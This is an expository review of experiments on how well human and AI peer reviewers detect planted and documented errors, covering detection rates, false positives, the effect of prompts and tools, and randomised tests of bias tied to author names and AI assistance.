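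The experts were supposed to mark an item as inadequate only if the omission would seriously hinder someone who wanted to combine the trial with others in a systematic review. A reviewer might reasonably have asked for more detail about an item that met this standard. Nobody had asked the reviewers to check these items, and missing information is a different sort of fault from a biased method. Still, the study gives no reason to think that reviewers are much better at finding natural faults than planted ones. An NHS summary, *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, mentions another result, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

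### Training and mentoring

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a one-day workshop on appraising trials, mailed a second group the same material to study at home, and gave a third group no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 of the nine major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group, against 76% of the untrained group), and they spent about as long on their reviews as untrained reviewers did.

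The paper concludes that short training has only a slight effect. That fairly describes the editors' scores for the reviews, which rose by at most 0.29 on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. It seems to slightly understate the effect on error detection, since the home-study group found nearly 50% more errors than the untrained group, though those reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. Six months later, the three groups found an average of 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71 errors, and the differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The untrained group had narrowed the gap by finding more errors than before, perhaps because the third paper was easier or because they had practised on the first two.

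Smith points out that most of the BMJ's reviewers had been reviewing for a long time, and that younger ones might learn more. Trials with beginners have not been encouraging either. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) sent 78 trainee neurologists up to five manuscripts, each with ten planted errors. Half of the trainees had a mentor who was supposed to discuss each review with them. Their reviews of the last manuscript were about as good with a mentor as without (3.25 and 3.06 on a five-point scale), but only 44 trainees reviewed it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

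The mentored trainees believed they had learned more, rating the improvement in their understanding of research methods at 3.69 out of 5, against 2.61 in the other group. But both groups scored lower on a knowledge test at the end than at the beginning. Similarly, about four in five of the BMJ's trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve. Anyone who trains people to judge AI critiques should therefore test them on known errors before and after the training, because trainees who are asked whether it helped will probably overstate the benefit.

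Reviews of the literature reach much the same conclusion. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled five comparisons of training, mentoring or feedback from editors with normal practice. They found no effect on the quality of reviews, but the results varied a lot between trials, and four of the five comparisons came from one journal. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

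### Checklists, reminders and statisticians

A journal can also tell reviewers what to look for instead of training them, or add a reviewer who looks for one kind of problem. Bruce and colleagues found two trials of each approach, all run by one research team at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. In these trials, the revised manuscripts were scored on a 34-item scale.

| Change to the review process | Manuscripts | Improvement, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
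|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | 105 | 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.98 |
| Using a reporting checklist | 152 | 0.19 | −0.22 to 0.61 |

The statisticians helped, but it's unclear whether the checklist did. The intervals overlap a great deal, so the trials don't show that a statistician is better than a checklist. The scale measures how clearly and fully a paper describes the research, so a study with a fatal flaw can still score well.

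Emailing reviewers a reminder of checklist items seems to do very little. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials at seven journals. In one, reviewers of trial results received an email listing ten important CONSORT items to check. The published articles reported 69.3% of the items adequately, compared with 66.6% when reviewers got no email. The other trial used a similar list for the plans of future trials, and the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it.

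Chauvin and colleagues got a far larger difference by making the checklist the reviewer's whole job. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial and gave them an online tool called COBPeer. The tool breaks each of the eight CONSORT items into short points, and the reviewer marks whether the manuscript covers each point. The reviewer also compares the main outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's public registration. After a training module, each researcher used the tool on one of the 119 manuscripts, with a suggested limit of 30 minutes.

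| | Journals' usual reviewers | One beginner with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (of 421 inadequate items) | 19% | 84% |
| False-positive rate (of 650 adequate items) | 20% | 37% |
| Precision | 38% | 59% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the usual reviewers, who had a whole paper to assess and didn't know anyone would study their reviews. It also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training or the narrow task. But beginners with half an hour each found over four times as many of these faults as the experts the journals had chosen, which suggests the experts missed them mainly because they weren't looking.

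The emails also asked reviewers to check specific items, but they may have failed because a reviewer can ignore an email, whereas COBPeer requires an answer on every point. The two studies also measured different things. Speich and colleagues looked at the published articles, where an omission could remain even if a reviewer had caught it, because the author might not have corrected it.

COBPeer's results for individual items show why a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. For reporting of harms, the beginners caught 97% of the inadequate cases but also complained about 92% of the adequate ones, so they were objecting to nearly every paper. For trial registration, they caught 89% of the inadequate cases and complained about only 5% of the adequate ones. Deciding whether authors have said enough about harms takes judgement, unlike checking whether a trial has a registration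 number. A developer who gives an AI critic a checklist could expect similar differences between items, and would need to measure false positives for each one.

### What several reviewers find together

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, so the detection rate of the group matters more to an editor than that of any single member. If each of *k* reviewers has a chance *d* of finding a given error, and they find errors independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

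1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

With three reviewers who each find 30% of the errors, this gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Real reviewers probably find fewer, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. The table compares three cases in which a single reviewer finds 30% of the errors on average. In the first, all errors are equally hard to find. In the second, a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each error in one half and a 10% chance of finding each error in the other. In the third, those chances are 60% and zero.

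| Reviewers | Equally hard errors | Chances of 50% and 10% | Chances of 60% and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 50% |

When errors differ in difficulty, extra reviewers mostly rediscover the easy ones. The BMJ's results seem to fit this pattern, since well over half of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted the biased randomisation, while the average for all major errors was about 30%. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together miss about a third of the errors. Because some errors are harder to find than others, they would miss more.

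Reviewers who look for different things can also find more errors together than independent reviewers would. Suppose a third of a paper's errors are statistical, a third clinical and a third ethical, and three specialists each find 90% of the errors in their own field and none elsewhere. Each specialist finds only 30% of all the errors, but together they find 90%. This may partly explain why adding a statistician improved papers at *Medicina Clínica*. It also suggests giving several AI critics separate tasks instead of asking each for a general critique, although critics built on the same model could still miss the same errors within each task.

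False positives add up across reviewers just as detections do. If three reviewers each complain about 20% of the sound passages, independently, at least one of them complains about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of those passages. In Chauvin's study, groups averaging 2.5 of the usual reviewers found 19% of the faults, so each reviewer found about 8% if they worked independently. On that assumption, a journal would need more than 20 of them to match the 84% that one beginner found with COBPeer, and together they would also complain about roughly 85% of the items that were fine.

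## Tests of AI reviewers on planted and documented errors

Many tests of AI reviewers use planted errors, as the BMJ's experiments did. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), one of the most thorough, tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. It also measured false alarms. The best reviewer on the astrophysics papers found 71% of the errors, and a different reviewer did best on the machine learning papers, finding 81%. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

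Human reviewers at medical journals typically found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted for them. But the audit didn't include human reviewers, so some of the difference could be because its errors were easier to find.

### Four types of error at three levels of severity

Zubeldia and colleagues made three copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors. A language model proposed the edits, and software checked that the edited papers still compiled.

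In one subtle citation error, a result quoted from another paper changed from 14.3% to 16.5%. In a blatant one, the upper limit on the energy of certain cosmic rays became a lower limit. A subtle numerical error changed a count of 47,279 galaxies to 47,269, and a blatant one turned 14 dwarf galaxies into 140. Three models from different companies then read each review and voted on whether it had found the planted errors.

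The table shows detection rates for three of the strongest systems, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, read each paper once without tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run code and download papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines models from three companies, checks calculations with software and reads some of the papers the manuscript cites.

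| Error type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% |
| General | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% |
| All | 61% / 81% | 61% / 73% | 71% / 77% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find, presumably because a reviewer often can't catch them without knowing or looking up what the cited paper says.

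Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones. These are average rates for all the systems except the two specially trained small models, again with astrophysics first:

| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

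General errors don't follow the pattern because many of the subtle ones were typos, such as "affect" for "effect". A typo is easier to spot than a method that contradicts the results, though it matters much less.

### What prompts, code and retrieval added

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report on the paper. They also tried a prompt of almost 6,000 words that explains which errors to look for and how to check for them.

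| Model | Short prompt, astrophysics | Short prompt, machine learning | Long prompt, astrophysics | Long prompt, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 64% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 44% | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 11% | 37% | 51% |

With the short prompt, the best and worst models were 49 percentage points apart in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. The long prompt reduced the gap to 24 and 30 points, mostly because the weaker models improved. The short prompt doesn't mention errors, so some of the original gap may come from how each model interpreted a vague request. The specific questions in COBPeer, the online checklist tool, seem to have helped human beginners in a similar way.

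Running code helped Claude Opus 4.7 find errors in astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, the model found 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical ones without tools, and 91% and 71% inside Claude Code. The tools made no significant difference on machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check. With the short prompt, however, Claude Code ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the same model without tools (29% against 37%).

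Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did so in the astrophysics test, even with the long prompt. Skepthical's procedure requires this step, and it found 21 of the 45 citation errors in astrophysics. Eleven of these came from the part of its review that compares claims with the cited papers. The other ten are 22% of the total, about the same rate as the better systems achieved without retrieval, so reading the sources may have roughly doubled the detection rate.

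In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest this is because the models' knowledge of that literature seemed better, and because more of the planted errors were recognisable without opening the cited paper (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics). Users who want an AI critic to check claims against sources may therefore have to force it to open the sources, at least in fields where the model's knowledge is weaker.

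Detection rates alone can mislead. A 471-word prompt that just names the four types of error, with brief examples, raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics to 69%, not significantly below the 71% of Skepthical, a more expensive system. But with that prompt, 17% of GPT-5.5's criticisms of the unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of Skepthical's.

With the short and long prompts, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were false. Among the stronger systems, 30% of criticisms of the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Models also made most of the judgements about which criticisms were false, and they agreed with one another less about these than about detections.

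### Errors that authors really made

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on documented errors instead of planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, for instance by withdrawing the paper or replying to a critic online. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors.

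That average combines very different results for different types of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but it found none of the duplicated or manipulated images, which account for 27 of the 91 errors.

Google researchers Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure for part of the same benchmark in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They tested the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science, which came from 26 papers. PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single call to its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%).

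PAT reviews a paper in four steps:

1. One agent divides the paper into segments that share a theme, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
2. The same agent gives each segment a computing budget based on how dense and complex it is.
3. Other agents check each segment in depth, with the whole paper available for context.
4. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems.

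Jayaram and colleagues designed PAT to use more than one call because checking a difficult proof can take more reasoning than fits in a single call. In one mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, but PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% does not measure a year's progress. The lower figure covers every type of error in SPOT, including image manipulation and mislabelled chemicals, whereas PAT's covers only the type on which o3 did best. The grading also differed. Son and colleagues counted a detection only if the model gave the right location and another model confirmed that it had described the same error. Jayaram and colleagues' grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of the researchers checked each grade.

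The comparison between PAT and the single call is fairer because both used the same papers, grader and underlying model. PAT found ten more errors, but some of that gain might come from the extra computation it used rather than from how it divides up the work. The test had only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for PAT's detection rate is wide, from about 74% to 96%.

Some of the answers might also be available online. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data, but this works less well for newer models, which could have been trained on the retraction notices too. PAT's last step also involves a web search. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested their own reviewer on withdrawn papers and turned off its literature search in case it found the retraction comments.

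### Why detection rates vary so much

Other benchmarks from 2026 report detection rates from about 12% to over 70%. The differences come partly from the AI reviewers and partly from what the researchers counted as an error.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built a benchmark called SPECS by having a model plant 783 errors of five kinds in 120 papers from AAAI-25, a large AI conference. GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43% of the errors, while a staged system based on GPT-5 found 64%. The staged system examines the paper once for each kind of error, running code in two of the stages and searching the web in another, then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. The same system reviewed nearly 23,000 submissions to the next year's conference, where most survey respondents who gave an opinion found its reviews useful.

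Two people also checked a sample of 35 planted errors to see whether a reviewer ought to mention them.

| Kind of error | Found with one prompt | Found by the staged system | Worth reporting, according to both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the main argument) | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
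| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

Both people thought that 22 of the 35 errors, or 63%, were worth reporting. If the sample is typical, a reviewer that reported every error worth reporting and ignored the rest would score about 63%. The staged system's detection rates were also lowest for presentation and significance, where the fewest errors were worth reporting. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been correct decisions not to report an error.

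The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some errors while compiling its review. Human reviewers may also notice an error and leave it out. With a staged AI system, researchers can measure this loss by comparing the final review with the notes from each stage.

A system's score also depends on how many criticisms it makes. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and tested four ways of reviewing them. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of the errors in 24 of the papers. OpenAIReview is an open-source system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5%, and "coarse", another open-source system, found no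 more than 20.7% with any model tested. But those two list only the five to ten most important problems in a paper, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments on a separate set of papers. A judge with little time might prefer the shorter list if it contained the serious errors.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. When Nguyen and colleagues used a single prompt and no special system, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, found 14.7% of the same errors in the same papers.

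This probably explains much of the gap between these results and the lowest rates in the literature. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers and tested two older models with public weights. The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when also instructed to cross-check numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Providing the papers' figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

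Similarly, in *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested a small model they had trained to keep a log of claims to verify as it read a paper. It found 27% of the planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative. These studies are useful for comparing methods, such as prompts with and without cross-checking instructions, but they give little evidence of how many errors a stronger model would miss.

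Even the strongest models don't all find the same errors. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran inside OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, nearly 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, the numerical errors in astrophysics that Skepthical and Claude Code found overlapped no more than expected by chance. Skepthical found 80% of those errors and Claude Code found 91%, so if their detections were independent, they would find about 98% together (1 − 0.20 × 0.09).

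### Whether planted errors are a fair test

Most of these benchmarks use a model to plant the errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be the kind that other models notice rather than the kind that would worry human experts. A high detection rate would then reflect similarities between models more than their ability to review science.

Teo and colleagues tested one AI reviewer on both planted and documented errors. They mapped the claims in 257 conference papers and then planted 1,164 contradictions, so they could tell how close each contradiction was to the paper's main conclusion. The reviewer found over 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim. An error counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. In papers that authors had withdrawn because of errors, the reviewer identified the author's stated problem in only 16% of cases, or 26% under a looser standard.

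Planted errors may well be easier to find, but the two sets of papers also differed in other ways. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues had designed their system for machine learning papers. The system also analyses only ten pages of the main text in depth, so it could miss an error in a long proof. Authors don't always say clearly what was wrong, either. One withdrew a paper because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". The AI review had questioned the proof of Lemma 9, but the stricter grader didn't accept this as a match.

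PAT found nearly 90% of a set of documented errors, so AI reviewers don't always struggle to find errors that people really made. But PAT used a newer model and far more computation than a single review, and it was tested only on equation and proof errors. The evidence doesn't show how much a typical detection rate would fall if researchers replaced planted errors with real ones.

In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine learning papers, yet it found fewer of them than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 did, whichever prompt it received. This is some evidence against models having a strong advantage at finding errors they planted themselves. It doesn't rule out a subtler problem, that the same kinds of error are easy for all the models to invent and to spot.

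People can check whether planted errors are real errors, but this doesn't make them representative. Nguyen and colleagues judged 33 of 40 sampled errors valid. When Teo and colleagues asked people how natural their planted contradictions sounded, only 8% sounded obviously AI-written, but 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer might catch those by noticing the poor fit, without understanding the science.

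Documented errors have their own bias, because a benchmark can include only those that somebody found. The hardest errors in the literature may still be undetected, and no benchmark of retractions can measure whether AI can find them.

### How often a criticism is right

Suppose an AI output contains 1,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. A critic catches 70% of the errors and also flags 10% of the sound claims.

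| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Sound | 980 | 98 | 882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 112 | 888 |

Only 14 of the 112 flags are correct, so the precision is 12.5%, or one in eight. In general, if a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the detection rate is *d* and the critic flags a share *f* of the sound claims,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A better detection rate would hardly improve the critic's precision. Even if it caught all 20 errors, only 17% of its flags would be correct (20 / 118). For half of its flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4%. If 20% of the claims were wrong, however, 64% of the original critic's flags would be correct.

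The absence of a flag is informative, even though most of the critic's flags are false alarms. Only six of the 888 unflagged claims are wrong, so a claim's chance of being wrong falls from 2% to about 0.7% when the critic doesn't flag it. But a judge who only wants to find the errors has to check 112 flagged claims and still misses six errors. In the earlier code-review example, checking a criticism took ten minutes and a false alarm wasted another twenty. At 12.5% precision, each correct criticism would have to save more than three and a half hours to make up for the time lost.

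Many benchmarks measure only detection, so they can't show whether an AI reviewer has this problem. SPECS does not measure false positives. Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark doesn't either, because nobody had established whether comments on the unaltered passages were correct. They did release OpenAIReview to the public and collect votes on its comments. Users disliked 283 comments, and a model attributed 109 of those dislikes to false positives. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the system's precision can't be determined from the votes. Jayaram and colleagues' comparison on SPOT also measures only detection, although only 56% and 65% of authors surveyed at two conferences said that PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

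Studies that report false positives get very different results, partly because some tested newer models and partly because they scored criticisms differently. In SPOT, o3's precision was only 6.1%. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were false, which seems to imply a precision above 90%. For SPOT, Son and colleagues counted every criticism outside the answer key as false. A paper might also contain undocumented errors, though they thought this unlikely after looking closely at some cases. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether each criticism was right, and did not count ambiguous ones as false.

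The figure of under 10% is a share of the criticisms, whereas the 10% in the example above is a share of the sound claims. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and roughly three of the 106 were clearly false. A judge given that list would have little reason to complain about false alarms, though some of the other criticisms might be ambiguous or trivial.

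### Why repeated runs find more errors but lower precision

One way to find more errors is to run the same reviewer several times and combine the results. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in an average single run and 37.8% at least once in four runs. The 21.1% figure comes from a slightly different count. If every error had been equally hard to find and the runs independent, four runs would have found about 56%. Some errors are probably much harder to find than others, as they are for human reviewers.

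Jayaram and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance each time of finding a critical error. After ten runs, somebody has to go through about 100 items to find one critical error. Precision tends to fall with more runs because a real error counts only once, however many runs find it, while each run can add new false ones. Independent runs may also check the same parts of a paper and miss others.

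The critic in the previous example shows how quickly precision can fall. The table assumes that separate runs are independent.

| Which claims the judge sees | Errors found, out of 20 | Sound claims flagged, out of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged in one run | 14.0 | 98 | 12.5% |
| Those flagged in either of two runs | 18.2 | 186 | 8.9% |
| Those flagged in any of three runs | 19.5 | 266 | 6.8% |
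| Those flagged in both of two runs | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |

Three runs find nearly all the errors but flag over a quarter of the sound claims. Keeping only the claims that two runs both flag raises precision to 50% but misses about half of the errors.

Runs of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model misreads the same equation every time, requiring several runs to agree will not remove the false alarm. This requirement can also discard too many correct criticisms, because Son and colleagues found that models rarely rediscovered the same error across eight runs.

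PAT instead relies on a final agent that merges duplicates and searches for evidence against doubtful criticisms. This is meant to keep the extra detections without passing on all the extra false alarms. A web search can show that a cited theorem doesn't exist, but it is less likely to settle whether a new proof contains a mistake. Authors who tried PAT reported that it sometimes marked valid arguments as incorrect because of faulty reasoning or a misreading of the text. Jayaram and colleagues say they are still working on this problem.

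## Randomised tests of bias in reviewers

A reviewer may judge the same paper differently depending on who wrote it, what it found or what another reviewer has already said about it. Records of past decisions can't easily show this, because if journals accept more papers by famous scientists, those scientists may simply write better papers. Researchers have run experiments that randomly vary what each reviewer sees. A famous name and a welcome result both had large effects, but there was little sign that reviewers stick to their first scores or follow whoever speaks first in a discussion.

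### Famous authors and unknown ones

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two methods at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups and showed the authors' names to only one group. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 papers ended up with only three reviews.

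They then estimated how the names changed a single-blind reviewer's odds of scoring a paper positively, given the scores from the double-blind reviewers.

| Feature of the paper | Odds of a positive score multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| Top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
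| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71 to 1.86 |
| Female author | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive score, having a famous author would raise the chance to about 41%. Reviewers who knew the authors' names gave nearly the same average score as those who didn't. The result for women was not statistically significant. Combined with earlier studies, it suggests that women are at a disadvantage, but some of those studies were not experiments.

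The estimates may overstate the bias, because the double-blind scores are a noisy measure of quality. The scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of about 0.55. In a regression like this one, roughly 45% of any real difference in quality would then look like bias. This could explain the whole effect of fame only if papers by famous authors scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher in double-blind review, which is a large difference but not an impossible one. Single-blind reviewers also knew the authors' names when they chose which papers they wanted to review, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies.

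An earlier experiment had a different result for universities. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, authors at top universities did about equally well either way, while those at middling universities did better when reviewers knew their names.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ruled out differences in quality by giving every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42, and both were members of the team. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

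| Author shown | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name roughly tripled the paper's odds of avoiding rejection compared with the anonymous version, and Inoua's name halved them. In an orthopaedic experiment that Tomkins and colleagues review, naming two past presidents of the field's American academy as authors also roughly tripled the odds of a favourable verdict. These effects are larger than the one at WSDM, perhaps because the authors were more eminent.

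Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings for the figures and tables, which they could see for themselves, and for whether the data supported the conclusions. This weakens one defence of single-blind review, that an author's record is useful evidence, especially about things a reviewer cannot check. The names were also poor evidence about this paper because Smith and Inoua had written it together.

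Inoua's disadvantage shrank when the invitation also named him. Reviewers who accepted that invitation judged the paper less harshly than those who discovered his name later, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous paper. Smith kept his advantage, and more of the people who replied agreed to review for him (38.5%, against 28.5% for Inoua). All the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study of peer review, though not the details of its design. Aczel and colleagues warn that knowing about the study can make experiments less realistic.

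### Hiding the author's name

Removing authors' names prevents this bias if reviewers cannot guess them. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that correctly identified 40–50% of authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers often guess wrong, but they can find many papers online before review. The American Economic Association abandoned double-blind review in 2011, partly for this reason.

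The Living Library's *Nudging Science Towards Fairer Evaluations* describes a policy at 57 physics journals that encouraged authors to anonymise their papers but did not require it. Across 156,015 submissions, first authors with more citations were less likely to anonymise. When anonymity is optional, a reviewer might therefore take a missing name as a sign that the author is not well known.

The benefit of switching to double-blind review is also hard to measure from publication records. The database conference SIGMOD switched in 2001, and a study five years later found no change in the success of senior authors. Another researcher applied a more standard statistical test to the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked at 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers had a smaller share of the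 papers at single-blind conferences. It controlled for each conference's size, age and reputation, but the conferences may have differed in other ways.

Even perfect anonymity would not remove most disagreement between reviewers. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 experiments and concluded that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. The blinding trials show that anonymity makes verdicts depend less on the author's name, which is a good reason to hide the name when it tells the judge little about the work. They do not show that anonymous reviews are more accurate.

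### Author identity and AI reviewers

Alharbi tested whether authors' affiliations affected two AI models' reviews. The models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the authors removed, with affiliations to highly ranked institutions, or with affiliations to invented institutions whose names suggested they were small.

| Average score out of 10 | No authors | High-prestige affiliations | Low-prestige affiliations |
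|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Affiliations made no significant difference to error detection either. The odds of finding a planted error were 1.09 times as high in papers with prestigious affiliations as in anonymous papers (*p* = 0.19), and 1.04 times as high in papers with obscure ones (*p* = 0.49). These p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.96 to 1.24 and 0.93 to 1.16, so a large effect is unlikely.

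The scores are weaker evidence. When the models read anonymous papers without figures, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances. Human averages for the same groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. If a model's score hardly changes with the quality of the paper, it is unlikely to change much with the author's affiliation. The experiment also tested the effect of institutions rather than famous people, and it used only two older models. Alharbi notes that earlier studies of other AI reviewers found a bias towards prestigious affiliations.

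Another concern is that reviewers who use AI will favour papers written with AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It counted a text as AI-assisted if word frequencies suggested that AI had written more than 15% of it. The study was observational, because nobody randomly assigned AI assistance to authors or reviewers.

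At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average scores did suggest favouritism.

| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both kinds of paper, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Allowing for subject area hardly changed this (0.376, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53). However, papers that got AI-assisted reviews may have differed in quality from those that didn't. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The extra gap for AI-assisted papers fell to 0.096 points and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.058). Among accepted papers, the regression found no significant favouritism at any of the three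 conferences.

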